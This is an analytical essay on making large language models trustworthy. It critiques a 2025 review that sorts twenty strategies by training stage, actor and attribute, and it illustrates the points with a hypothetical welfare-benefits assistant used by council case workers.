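# Making large language models trustworthy: strategies for pre-training, post-training and inference, and who is responsible for each

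## Trust, trustworthiness and the stages of building a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and companies and public bodies use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. The models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, treat similar people differently, repeat private information or comply with requests designed to trick them. Researchers call the qualities that guard against such failures trustworthiness, though they do not agree on what it covers. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty strategies for improving it. Only 18 of the 68 papers they selected for close reading defined trust or trustworthiness even implicitly, and the definitions differed.

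This section uses a hypothetical case to define its terms. A software firm wants to sell an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. Training a language model would cost far more than the firm has, so it rents one from a company that trains them, writes instructions for it, connects it to the benefit regulations and adds a chat window. A city council buys the product for its case workers. During a meeting with a claimant, a case worker asks the assistant whether someone who works sixteen hours a week and rents from a relative can still get housing support. The case worker reads the answer and advises the claimant.

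The company that trained the model is the model developer, the firm is the application builder, the council is the deploying organisation (the "deployer" in EU law) and the case worker is the user. The claimant has none of these roles and never sees the chat window, but a wrong answer could leave her unable to pay her rent.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if its qualities justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, drew the same distinction for people at work, treating trustworthiness as a quality of the trusted party and trusting as something the other party does.

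Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 questionnaire studies, several of which show trust varying for reasons unrelated to how well a system works. In one, people who received no information about an AI system's performance reported higher trust than people who received some. In another, older adults rated the competence, benevolence and integrity of tools for detecting fake reviews far higher than younger adults did. So if a council's survey finds that its case workers trust the assistant, the council still has to check the assistant's answers to find out whether it is trustworthy.

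The useful aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. Trust should vary by task because performance does. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who confidently lets a model write routine code but hesitates to let it write tests. Similarly, the benefits assistant might be good at finding the rule on renting from a relative and bad at working out an award for someone with irregular earnings. A case worker who trusted it equally on both tasks would then be wrong about at least one.

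A simple calculation shows what it would take for trust in the assistant to match its trustworthiness. Suppose that looking up the regulation takes five minutes and catches every error, while correcting a wrong decision takes four hours. Relying on the assistant without checking then saves time only if fewer than one answer in 48 is wrong (240 minutes divided by 5). Counting the claimant's loss as well would lower the tolerable error rate further.

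Software developers can trust a model too much. Khati and colleagues describe research on coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which often produced insecure code that developers failed to recognise as flawed. Developers were more likely to use a suggestion without enough scrutiny when the weakness was subtle. A security hole seldom stops a program from running, so the developer gets no warning from the result. The case worker has much the same problem, because a wrong statement of the rules reads exactly like a correct one.

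The evidence on trust that is too low comes from an experiment with trivia questions. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2024), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general-knowledge questions and planted an error in the third. Trust dropped at once, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly as correct answers continued. Some participants still voiced distrust at the end. Each participant also received one of three remedies (confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback), and recovery did not differ among them. Since everyone got a remedy, the comparison cannot show whether any of them worked better than none. Errors in trivia also have no real consequences, and trust ratings and accuracy rates are on different scales,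 so it is a matter of judgement how far trust fell below what the model deserved. Still, a case worker who gets a bad answer in the first week may go back to the paper manual and keep using it, even if the assistant would have been right 19 times in 20.

### Ability, benevolence, integrity and the trouble with software

Much of the research on trust in AI borrows its framework from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Whether one person trusts another depends, in their model, on the first person's general propensity to trust and on how he or she perceives the other in respect of:

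- ability, the skills that give a party influence within some specific domain;
- benevolence, the extent to which the party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive;
- integrity, the party's adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. If a senior colleague is brilliant and honest but has no attachment to the employee, the employee would be unwise to confess mistakes to him, because he might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could also do damage. Six of the 18 definitions that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected build explicitly on this account.

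Later writers added predictability. Dietz and Den Hartog listed it beside the other factors in 2006, defined it as consistency and regularity of behaviour, and cited arguments for it from 1996 and 2000. The addition is therefore much older than the work of Martell and colleagues, whom Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues credit with it. Mayer and colleagues had considered the idea and refused to equate predictability with trust. In their example, a boss who always "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing him bad news. The objection is sound, but it only shows that predictability is not enough on its own.

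It is worth listing separately for language models in particular because the same request can produce different responses, as Khati and colleagues note. Two case workers could ask the housing question in identical words, get different answers, and give two claimants opposite advice. If the assistant always made the same mistake, the council could at least warn its staff about it.

Benevolence is hard to apply to software, which has no goodwill towards a claimant. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives to act "with volition". Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite a review of trust in information technology by Mary Lacity and co-authors, which objects that applying benevolence to technology risks treating it as a person. In an earlier white-paper version of that review, *IT's a Matter of Trust*, Lacity, Schuetz and colleagues (2023)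 sorted 214 empirical articles by what they measured. Only 2 assessments singled out the benevolence of a technology, against 20 for the benevolence of a person or organisation. Another 21 papers measured trust in a technology along several dimensions at once, and some of those used all of Mayer's factors, including benevolence. Lacity and colleagues also identified an alternative they call artifact-based trust, the belief that a product is dependable, helpful, functional and accurate.

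People do, however, respond to software as if it meant well. Aquilino and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on feelings of care and attachment. They suggest that human-like features and regular use may strengthen affective trust even if users haven't carefully assessed what the system can do. A questionnaire about an assistant's benevolence can therefore measure a real impression in the user's mind, but not a quality of the assistant.

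Benevolence and integrity do make sense as questions about organisations, such as whether the software firm earns more when case workers use the assistant for tasks it does badly, or whether the council will correct a wrong decision when it discovers one. Parashou, in a 2025 essay on trust in language models, also points out that the older frameworks were not designed for systems that keep changing. The firm's product can behave differently after an update that no case worker has noticed.

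### The attributes, and how they conflict

"Trustworthy" is too broad to test, so researchers break it into attributes. Definitions vary by author, and the following are working definitions.

| Attribute | Meaning | A failure in the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system gives correct answers, consistently, on the task it is meant for | It quotes last year's earnings limit |
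| Robustness | Performance holds up when requests are unusual, badly worded or hostile | A misspelt benefit name produces rules for a different benefit |
| Safety | The system's output does not cause or assist harm | It suggests that a tenant facing eviction stop paying rent |
| Fairness | The system does not serve some groups worse than others without good reason | It misses entitlements more often for claimants with foreign names |
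| Privacy | Personal information goes only where the law or the person's consent allows | One claimant's medical details turn up in another's answer |
| Transparency | People can find out what the system is, what went into it and how well it performs | The council cannot learn which edition of the regulations it draws on |
| Explainability | A person can learn why the system gave a particular answer | It offers a plausible reason that played no part in the answer |
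| Accountability | An identifiable party answers for the outcome and can put it right | The firm and the council each refer a complaint to the other |

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. The European Commission's expert group on AI combined them in its 2019 ethics guidelines, a non-binding document that sets out seven principles. Under the transparency principle, as Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues summarise it, AI should be explainable and information should be clear. Yet a firm can publish everything about its product and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Another of the seven principles, human agency and oversight, depends at least as much on how the council organises its work as on the software.

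Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also counted how often each term occurs: transparency 12 times, explainability and reliability 9 each, privacy 6, fairness 5 and robustness 4. The ranking deserves some caution, because they state that it comes from the synonyms they list beside the 18 definitions, but only five of those lists contain the word transparency and only two mention explainability in any form. The counts also measure what academics write about, which may not be what a claimant most needs.

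Improving one attribute can worsen another, as refusals show. Suppose, with invented figures, that case workers ask the assistant 100 questions a week and it gets 6 wrong. Thirty of the questions are about disability benefits, and they account for 4 of the 6 errors. The firm then instructs the assistant to decline every question about disability benefits. Wrong answers drop from 6 to 2, and the error rate among the answers it still gives drops from 6 per cent to just under 3. The assistant is safer and more reliable by those measures, but it also stops giving 26 correct answers a week, more than a quarter of its previous total. That loss falls entirely on questions about disabled people's entitlements, which is a problem of fairness. Claimants gain if case workers look up the rule after a refusal, but may end up worse off than before if case workers guess.

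Privacy and fairness can also conflict. To find out whether the assistant serves ethnic minorities worse, someone has to record claimants' ethnicity, which a cautious privacy policy would keep out of the system.

### From raw text to an answer

In pre-training, the first and largest training stage, the developer gathers a huge collection of text, typically web pages, books and computer code, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, at random values. At each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

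penalty = −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of about 0.22. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and patterns of argument. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicts the collected text, so if many websites repeat the same mistake about housing support, predicting that mistake lowers the penalty.

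Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. If someone types in a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Pre-training also determines the model's size and architecture, most of the information it learns, and the cutoff date for that information.

Post-training changes the weights further, using much less data than pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer builds a measure of their preferences and trains the model to give answers that score well on it. During post-training, a model learns to follow instructions, keep to a tone and decline some requests. Post-training can also add knowledge, but developers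 use it mostly to shape how the model uses what it learned in pre-training. An application builder can do further post-training if the developer's terms and tools allow it. When post-training ends, the weights are fixed and the developer releases them as a version of the model.

Inference means running that finished version to answer a request. The input is a single stretch of text that joins the firm's instructions, any documents the firm's software has found, the conversation so far and the case worker's question. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The randomness is one reason identical questions can get different answers. The weights do not change during inference, so if a case worker corrects the assistant about the earnings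 limit, the correction lasts only while it remains in the input text. A new conversation starts without it unless someone has stored the correction and supplies it again, or has used it in later training.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues use "post-training" more loosely, to include some techniques that don't change the weights, such as supplying documents with a request. The stricter sense is more practical because it shows who can act. Suppose the earnings limit for housing support rises in April, and the model's pre-training text ends the previous autumn. The model developer could train on newer text, but is unlikely to do so for one city's case workers. The firm cannot change the pre-training, but it can add the new regulation to the documents the assistant receives, or add a filter that blocks any answer containing the old figure. The council can tell staff not to use the assistant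 for earnings questions until the firm has updated it, and can give them time to check. The case worker can paste the new figure into the question, or look up the rule and disregard the answer.

These powers also depend on one another. If the developer replaces the model behind the service with a newer version, the firm's test results apply only to the old one. The firm may not find out about the change unless its contract requires notice or it runs the tests again.

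## Sorting twenty strategies by stage, actor and attribute

The firm that sells the benefits assistant can take fewer measures than the company that developed the model, and the council that buys the assistant can take fewer still. A list of who can take each measure, and at what stage, would save all of them some wasted effort. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues compiled one from the papers they read closely. It works well as an inventory, but they put several strategies in the wrong stage, and these errors undermine one of their main findings, that most strategies belong to post-training.

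### The 2019 grid

Lists of this kind have a precedent in AI ethics. In the three years to 2019, companies, governments and academics published more than 70 sets of principles, few of which told developers what to do. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) cited a finding that 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions, and set out to collect the existing tools for machine learning in general.

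Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 of the more than 1,000 results their searches returned, and arranged the tools in a grid. The rows were five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, by which they meant that a system should be understandable and accountable. The columns were seven stages of a project: developing the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. The row for non-maleficence, for example, included principles of privacy by design at the business-case stage, a program that strips out unneeded personal data at the data stage, and a procedure for a privacy audit at the monitoring stage.

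The tools were unevenly spread. Developers had the most tools for explaining a system's decisions after the fact, during testing. Almost none covered deployment, and almost all the tools for beneficence belonged to the planning stages. Most tools also came with little help on how to use them.

Morley and colleagues conceded that the neat stages in their columns do not always exist in practice, and they worried that a developer who had already started building might think it too late to consult the people affected. This problem is worse for language models, because one company may finish training a model long before another company thinks of a use for it.

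### The twenty strategies

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite the 2019 work but consider reviews from before the language-model boom less relevant to their own. Their table has three stages, compared with seven in the grid. It also has a column for the responsible actor, which Morley and colleagues did not need because they wrote only for developers. The stages, actors and attributes below are as Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues give them, but the explanations in brackets are additions.

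| # | Strategy | Attributes | Actor | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reliability, robustness, fairness | Developer | Post-training |
| 2 | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Faithfulness, transparency, reliability | Developer | Post-training |
| 3 | Training | Robustness, accuracy | Developer | Pre-training |
| 4 | Human in the loop (a person evaluates the output) | Fairness, transparency, user trust | User | Inference |
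| 5 | Stakeholder feedback (comments from experts) | Trust calibration, social acceptability | User | Inference |
| 6 | Prompt engineering (careful wording of requests) | Safety, controllability, fairness | User | Inference |
| 7 | Evaluation | Accountability, transparency | Developer | Post-training |
| 8 | Contextual explanation (explanations with relevant background) | Explainability, transparency | Developer | Pre-/post-training |
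| 9 | In-context learning (examples placed in the request) | Adaptability, efficiency, fairness | Developer | Post-training |
| 10 | RAG-Ex (a framework for explaining RAG answers) | Explainability, transparency | Developer | Post-training |
| 11 | Uncertainty expression | Transparency, explainability, reliability | Developer | Post-training |
| 12 | Self-explanations (reasons that the model writes for its answer) | Explainability, interpretability | Developer | Post-training |
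| 13 | Post-release audits | Transparency, accountability, explainability, ethics | Developer | Post-training |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Alignment | Developer/user | Inference |
| 15 | Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in the output) | Explainability | Developer | Inference |
| 16 | Blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter) | Security, transparency, tamper-resistance | Developer | Post-training |
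| 17 | Knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) | Transparency, explainability | Developer | Post-training |
| 18 | Data curation | Fairness, bias mitigation | Developer | Pre-training |
| 19 | External tools, e.g. search engines | Explainability | Developer | Inference |
| 20 | Explainability techniques such as LIME and SHAP (estimates of how much each part of the input mattered) | Explainability, interpretability, transparency | Developer | Post-training |

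Of the 20 strategies, 12 apply in post-training, 6 at inference and 2 in pre-training. The post-training count includes contextual explanation, which also applies in pre-training. Developers are responsible for 16 strategies, users for 3, and both for RLHF. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues give users 4, which is the total if RLHF is included.

The entries vary widely in size, so these totals mean less than they seem to. "Training" covers most of a stage, while RAG-Ex is a single research framework. Some entries also overlap. RAG-Ex explains the answers of a RAG system, so it could be part of row 2 or row 20, and listing it separately adds one to the post-training total. In-context learning is a way of writing a prompt, and knowledge graphs and search engines are both sources a RAG system can use.

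### What the attributes column leaves out

Thirteen rows mention explainability or transparency (Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues say 14). These principles were similarly prominent in the 2019 grid. Morley and colleagues suggested that this was because explaining a decision looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, and because people expect an explainable system to be easier to hold to the other principles. They were sceptical of the result because such statistical explanations did little to give the people affected more control.

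Privacy does not appear in any of the twenty rows, although it was among the most common terms in the definitions that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected. Safety appears once, under prompt engineering, which the table assigns to users. Read literally, the table would make case workers responsible for the only measure listed as improving the assistant's safety. Two other entries, "user trust" and "trust calibration", describe the user rather than the system.

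The column records what each strategy is supposed to improve, but at least two rows do not match their source. The table cites only one survey for both data curation and external tools. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) discusses both as remedies for hallucination, since curating training data can give a model more knowledge and a search engine can give it current information. The table credits data curation with fairness and bias mitigation, and external tools with explainability. (Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite the survey's 2024 journal version, which may differ in places.) If the benefits firm wanted to stop its assistant quoting last year's earnings limit, it would look for "reliability" in the column and miss search tools, one of the more obvious remedies.

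### Strategies in the wrong stage

The table lists RAG and in-context learning under post-training, but both only add text to the request, so they are misplaced if post-training has to change the weights. The table also lists RLHF under inference, although it is a form of training.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues probably put RLHF there because they had the feedback in mind. They describe the user's part in RLHF as giving feedback on, or labelling, the generated output, which requires the model to have produced some first. But a rating has no effect on the model until a developer trains on it. Chen and Shu, whom they cite for this row, list RLHF among training-stage methods, and knowledge retrieval and prompting among inference-stage methods. Chen and Shu's division isn't perfectly clean, because they also count model editing as inference, and this often changes some of the model's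 weights.

There is a possible defence of the table. Perhaps "post-training" means whatever a developer sets up after pre-training, and "inference" means whatever happens once a request arrives. A RAG system does need preparation, since someone has to collect and index the regulations before the first question. The trouble is that the table doesn't follow this rule consistently:

- RAG is under post-training, but a search engine that fetches text for the model is under inference.
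- In-context examples are under post-training, but prompt engineering, which includes choosing examples, is under inference.
- Self-explanations are under post-training, but chain of thought, in which the model also writes out reasons, is under inference.

None of the three stages suits evaluation, audits or blockchain. A developer can evaluate a base model, a fine-tuned model or a finished product. An audit after release takes place while people are using the model, but it doesn't change the weights or any particular answer. Blockchain records information and makes tampering easier to detect. The 2019 grid had columns for testing and monitoring, which would have suited at least two of these strategies.

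### Sorting by what a measure changes

Sorting the strategies by what each one acts on is more consistent. A strategy can shape the base model before or during its training, change the weights afterwards, act around a model whose weights stay fixed, or assess and keep records without intervening in answers. The next table counts the same twenty strategies this way. The count is new and was not published by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues or in the other works cited here. The last column shows what an application builder such as the benefits firm can do with a rented model.

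| What the measure does | Strategies | Total | Open to the application builder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes the base model before or during its training | Training (3), data curation (18) | 2 | No |
| Changes the weights afterwards | Supervised fine-tuning (1), RLHF (14) | 2 | Only if the model developer offers the service or releases the weights |
| Acts around a fixed model | RAG (2), human in the loop (4), stakeholder feedback (5), prompt engineering (6), contextual explanation (8), in-context learning (9), RAG-Ex (10), uncertainty expression (11), self-explanations (12), chain of thought (15), knowledge graph (17), external tools (19), explainability techniques (20) | 13 | Yes, though 4 and 5 also need people outside the firm, and parts of 20 need access to the model's internals |
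| Assesses or keeps records | Evaluation (7), post-release audits (13), blockchain (16) | 3 | Yes, for its own product |

Eight of these placements are debatable:

- "Training" (3) has one source, a framework by Bhattacharya, Ye and colleagues for learning with noisy labels, meaning labels that are sometimes wrong. Labelled examples are more typical of fine-tuning than of next-token prediction, so the row may belong with the measures that change the weights afterwards.
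- A builder can ask for uncertainty (11), self-explanations (12) or step-by-step reasoning (15) in its instructions, but a model developer can also train a model to provide them.
- A program can consult a knowledge graph (17) while answering. A developer can also use one in training, and Chen and Shu list "knowledge grounding" among training methods.
- RAG-Ex (10) and the explainability techniques (20) act around the model if the case worker sees the explanation beside the answer. If only an engineer sees it, while hunting for faults, they are assessment.
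- Stakeholder feedback (5) is also assessment if experts comment on a batch of old answers.

If all eight moved, the totals would change from 2, 2, 13 and 3 to 1, 7, 6 and 6, so the exact figures depend heavily on judgement. Even then, only 7 strategies would change the weights after pre-training, far fewer than the 12 listed under post-training in the original table.

The claim that most strategies belong to post-training is therefore false for this list if "post-training" is used in the strict sense. If the term means any time after pre-training, the claim is true but not very informative, because the term then covers 18 of the twenty strategies, all except "training" and data curation.

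The difference could affect the benefits firm's budget. Someone who read only the printed totals might expect the firm to need training data, specialist engineers and permission to alter the model. On the new count, the firm can try most of the listed measures by changing the model's inputs or how its answers are handled. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the small number of pre-training strategies to the cost of collecting data and training models. This is plausible under either sorting, since most researchers cannot afford to train a large model from scratch.

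None of this shows that the thirteen strategies acting around a fixed model work, or that they work equally well for language models. Chari and colleagues' paper, the source for contextual explanation, concerns predictions of risk in type 2 diabetes. Mersha and colleagues tested the explainability techniques on encoder-based language models, which are usually used to classify or represent text rather than write answers. Results from such systems may not carry over to an assistant that writes several paragraphs.

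### Two kinds of developer

The word "developer" in the table covers both the company that trains the model and the firm that builds a product with it. Of the 16 strategies assigned to developers alone, the benefits firm cannot carry out two, training and data curation, because both happened before it rented the model. It can choose the regulations that its RAG system searches, but this doesn't change the text the model was trained on. Whether the firm can do supervised fine-tuning depends on the contract. It can apply the remaining 13 strategies to its own product, except for explainability techniques that need access to the model's internals.

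The model developer has much wider technical reach, and if it runs its own chat service, it can also add documents, tools and instructions there. It has no such control over the benefits product: it doesn't choose which edition of the regulations the firm loads, and it may not know the product exists. So even where both companies can use a strategy such as evaluation, they would test different things. The model developer can test the model on general questions, and the firm can test whether the whole product gives the right answer about renting from a relative.

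"User" is also too broad. Prompt engineering is listed as the user's job, but the firm writes the standing instructions that precede every question, and the case worker adds a sentence or two. A case worker can review an answer only if the council allows the time. Who should answer for a failure is a separate question, because being able to carry out a measure does not by itself oblige someone to do it.

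### A scheme that draws the line elsewhere

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint posted in May that has not been through peer review, covers only measures that control a model's behaviour after training. It sorts them by where they intervene:

- External controls work around the model. They comprise context engineering (prompts, examples, retrieved documents and tools), guardrails, and decoding strategies, which adjust the probabilities of the next token before the software picks one.
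- Internal manipulations work inside it. They comprise representation engineering, which alters the model's intermediate calculations while it runs, unlearning, which suppresses or removes particular knowledge, and pruning, which removes weights or larger components.
- System-level orchestration coordinates several models, for example by having them debate or check one another's answers.

The scheme puts RAG and in-context examples at inference, as Chen and Shu do but the 2025 table does not. It differs from the new count on pruning. Pruning changes the model by removing weights, so a rule based on the weights would group it with fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* counts it as an inference-time strategy because a company can do it after the original training ends. That boundary is defensible for an engineer deciding what can still be done to a released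 model, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know whether last month's test results describe the model now in use.

The scheme's main practical advantage is that it accounts for access to the model. A builder can apply external controls to a rented model because they don't require access to its internals, whereas internal manipulations do. However, the preprint may overstate how readily a builder can use decoding methods on a rented model. Some of the methods it cites compare the token probabilities of two models, and a rented service may not reveal enough of those probabilities.

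Of the scheme's seven categories of method, only context engineering has a clear counterpart in the list of twenty. The list omits guardrails, so it has no row for a filter that blocks any answer containing the old earnings limit, even though this is one of the simplest things the benefits firm could add. The scheme itself covers technical controls and has no category for a case worker who reads the answer before advising a claimant.

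### Placing a new measure

Someone who comes across a measure on neither list can place it by asking three questions.

1. **What does the measure change?** If it changes the base model's data or training, it belongs to pre-training. If it changes the weights later, it belongs to post-training. If the weights stay fixed and it affects a request, an answer or what a person does with the answer, it acts at inference. If it only tests or records, it is assessment, and the person placing it should note which version of the model or product it covers.
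2. **Who has the access it needs?** The answer may be different for two measures at the same stage. Steering a model's intermediate calculations leaves the weights alone, as a better prompt does, but the benefits firm can write a prompt for a rented model and usually cannot reach the calculations.
3. **Which failure should become rarer?** The answer identifies the attribute and suggests what to count. For a search tool, the firm could count answers that quote an outdated limit, with and without the tool. If nobody can name a failure, the claimed attribute is little more than a label.

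Some measures have to be split up before the questions can be applied to them. Suppose the firm adds a thumbs-down button to the assistant. If the clicks go into a log that an engineer reads every month, the button is part of assessment. If a click sends the answer to a supervisor before the claimant receives any advice, the button acts at inference, and the council has to provide the supervisor. If the firm passes the clicks to the model developer and the developer trains on them, that is post-training, and the case worker who clicked has no say in whether it happens.

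## How often the literature mentions each strategy

For each of the twenty strategies, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also listed the papers that discuss it. Supervised fine-tuning appears in the most papers, six, followed by RAG with four. These counts are weak evidence of what the benefits firm should try first, because the whole list comes from 19 papers, more than half of the strategies appear in only one of them, and researchers who counted papers in other ways got quite different results.

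### From 2,006 papers to 19

On 21 February 2025, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings. They looked for work since 2019 that mentioned language models or generative AI together with any word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 2,006 papers remained, 1,434 of them from 2024. They ran statistics on the full set but closely read only the 68 papers with a "trust" word in the abstract. They found at least one strategy in 19 of these.

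The figure of 68 is oddly low. Every paper in the set matched "trust" or "ethic" in its title, abstract or keywords, so one would expect more than 3.4 per cent to use a "trust" word in the abstract. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues describe no other filter, so anyone repeating the study should check this step first.

Searching for "trust" also brings in many papers about people's attitudes rather than the qualities of a system. In a map of keywords that often occur together, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues found "trust" grouped with "acceptance", "perceptions" and "adoption". One of the 68 papers is titled *Would You Trust an AI Chef?* Such a study may be good but contain nothing that the benefits firm could build. The search also misses a paper that reports halving a model's false statements if the paper describes the result as "factuality" and its abstract doesn't mention trust.

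The search also left out arXiv, the website where AI researchers post papers before peer review. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues wanted only peer-reviewed work and acknowledged that they might miss recent developments. The loss appears to have been large. In their statistics, the 2,006 papers cite arXiv 10,237 times, ten times as often as the next source, the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Some of those preprints later appeared in journals or proceedings, so the figure overstates what the search missed. Still, when discussing what trustworthiness consists of, they cite two arXiv preprints that their rules would have excluded.

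### How thin the counts are

The 19 papers account for 35 mentions, if a paper counts once for each strategy it supports.

| Papers | Strategies |
|---|---|
| 6 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| 4 | RAG |
| 2 each | Human in the loop, prompt engineering, evaluation, in-context learning, RLHF, chain of thought, knowledge graph |
| 1 each | Training, stakeholder feedback, contextual explanation, RAG-Ex, uncertainty expression, self-explanations, post-release audits, blockchain, data curation, external tools, explainability techniques |

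Below the top two, the strategies have such similar counts that they can hardly be ranked. The review also gives some strategies more prominence than their counts justify. Its abstract lists RAG, explainability techniques and audits as examples, although only one paper mentions each of the last two. In their discussion, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues recommend combining technical measures such as RAG and knowledge graphs with audits and human review. Two papers mention knowledge graphs, the same number as for six other strategies.

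Chen and Shu's survey of misinformation has a large effect on the totals because it counts toward seven of the twenty rows: fine-tuning, human in the loop, RLHF, chain of thought, knowledge graphs, data curation and external tools. Without it, data curation and external tools would not be on the list, four other strategies would have one paper instead of two, and fine-tuning's lead over RAG would narrow to five papers to four.

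A second article on false information, by Barman, Guo and Conlan, is a source for four rows of the table. Together with Chen and Shu's article, it accounts for 11 of the 35 mentions, including every mention of RLHF and chain of thought. Neither article was written to compare ways of making an assistant trustworthy.

Judging by their titles, several of the other sources are further from the subject. The six sources for fine-tuning include an analysis of privacy standards for cloud computing, a study of ChatGPT in insurance and a comparison of programs that detect fake news. Fine-tuning a model to label news articles as fake differs from fine-tuning an assistant not to state falsehoods. Of the two papers for "evaluation", one is about language models' misuse of Java security functions and the other is about classifying relations in languages with little training data. The papers on noisy labels,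 diabetes risk and encoder models are each the only source for a row.

Peer review doesn't guarantee much detail either. At least six of the 19 papers run to six pages or fewer. Two, the noisy-labels paper cited for "training" and one of the four papers cited for RAG, are two pages long, which leaves little room to report an experiment.

### Counting attributes by row and by paper

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues counted rows and concluded that explainability and transparency dominate their list. Counting papers gives a somewhat different result. The last column of the table below adds up the papers behind each row, so fine-tuning counts six times and blockchain once.

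| Attribute | Rows (of 20) | Paper mentions (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 10 | 16 |
| Explainability | 9 | 11 |
| Fairness | 5 | 13 |
| Reliability | 3 | 11 |
| Robustness | 2 | 7 |
| Accountability | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |

Explainability appears in three times as many rows as reliability but has the same number of mentions, because most of its rows are narrow entries with one paper each, such as RAG-Ex and self-explanations, while reliability is listed for the two strategies with the most papers. Fairness appears in fewer rows than explainability but has more mentions.

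The two columns show that explainability's dominance depends partly on how finely someone divides the strategies, although transparency leads either way. The last column isn't a better measure of what researchers care about. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues assigned attributes to rows, so the fake-news comparison adds one to fairness whether or not it discusses fairness.

### Starting from companies and universities

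*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) selects papers by institution. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database that includes most arXiv papers. OpenAlex has nothing from Anthropic, so the study also includes papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

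To find work on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for more than twenty words, including "privacy", "robustness", "testing" and "trust". About half of the papers matched. A language model then checked each match, which left 1,178 papers (795 academic and 383 corporate). A language model also assigned each of these to one of eight topics, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, and privacy and security. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version with the same title and totals in the journal *IEEE Access*.

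Safety and reliability made up 12 per cent of the universities' output and 16 per cent of the companies'. Credit for joint papers is divided by author, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, it counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias made up a much larger share of the universities' work than of the companies'.

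Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the risks that arise once people are using a product. To measure this, they searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and accuracy. Only 6 per cent of academic papers and 4 per cent of corporate ones contained any of these keywords.

The gap between companies and universities varies by area. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. On medicine the counts were 53 and 9, and on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, they were 28 and 24. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy took up about 1.6 per cent of the companies' output and 0.8 per cent of the universities'. Companies therefore gave accuracy proportionally more attention than universities did, although hallucination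 is among the gaps that Strauss and colleagues criticise.

All these figures are probably too low, because the keyword lists were short. The medical list included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", but a paper on diagnosis might contain none of those terms. The accuracy list would miss a paper that used only the term "truthfulness".

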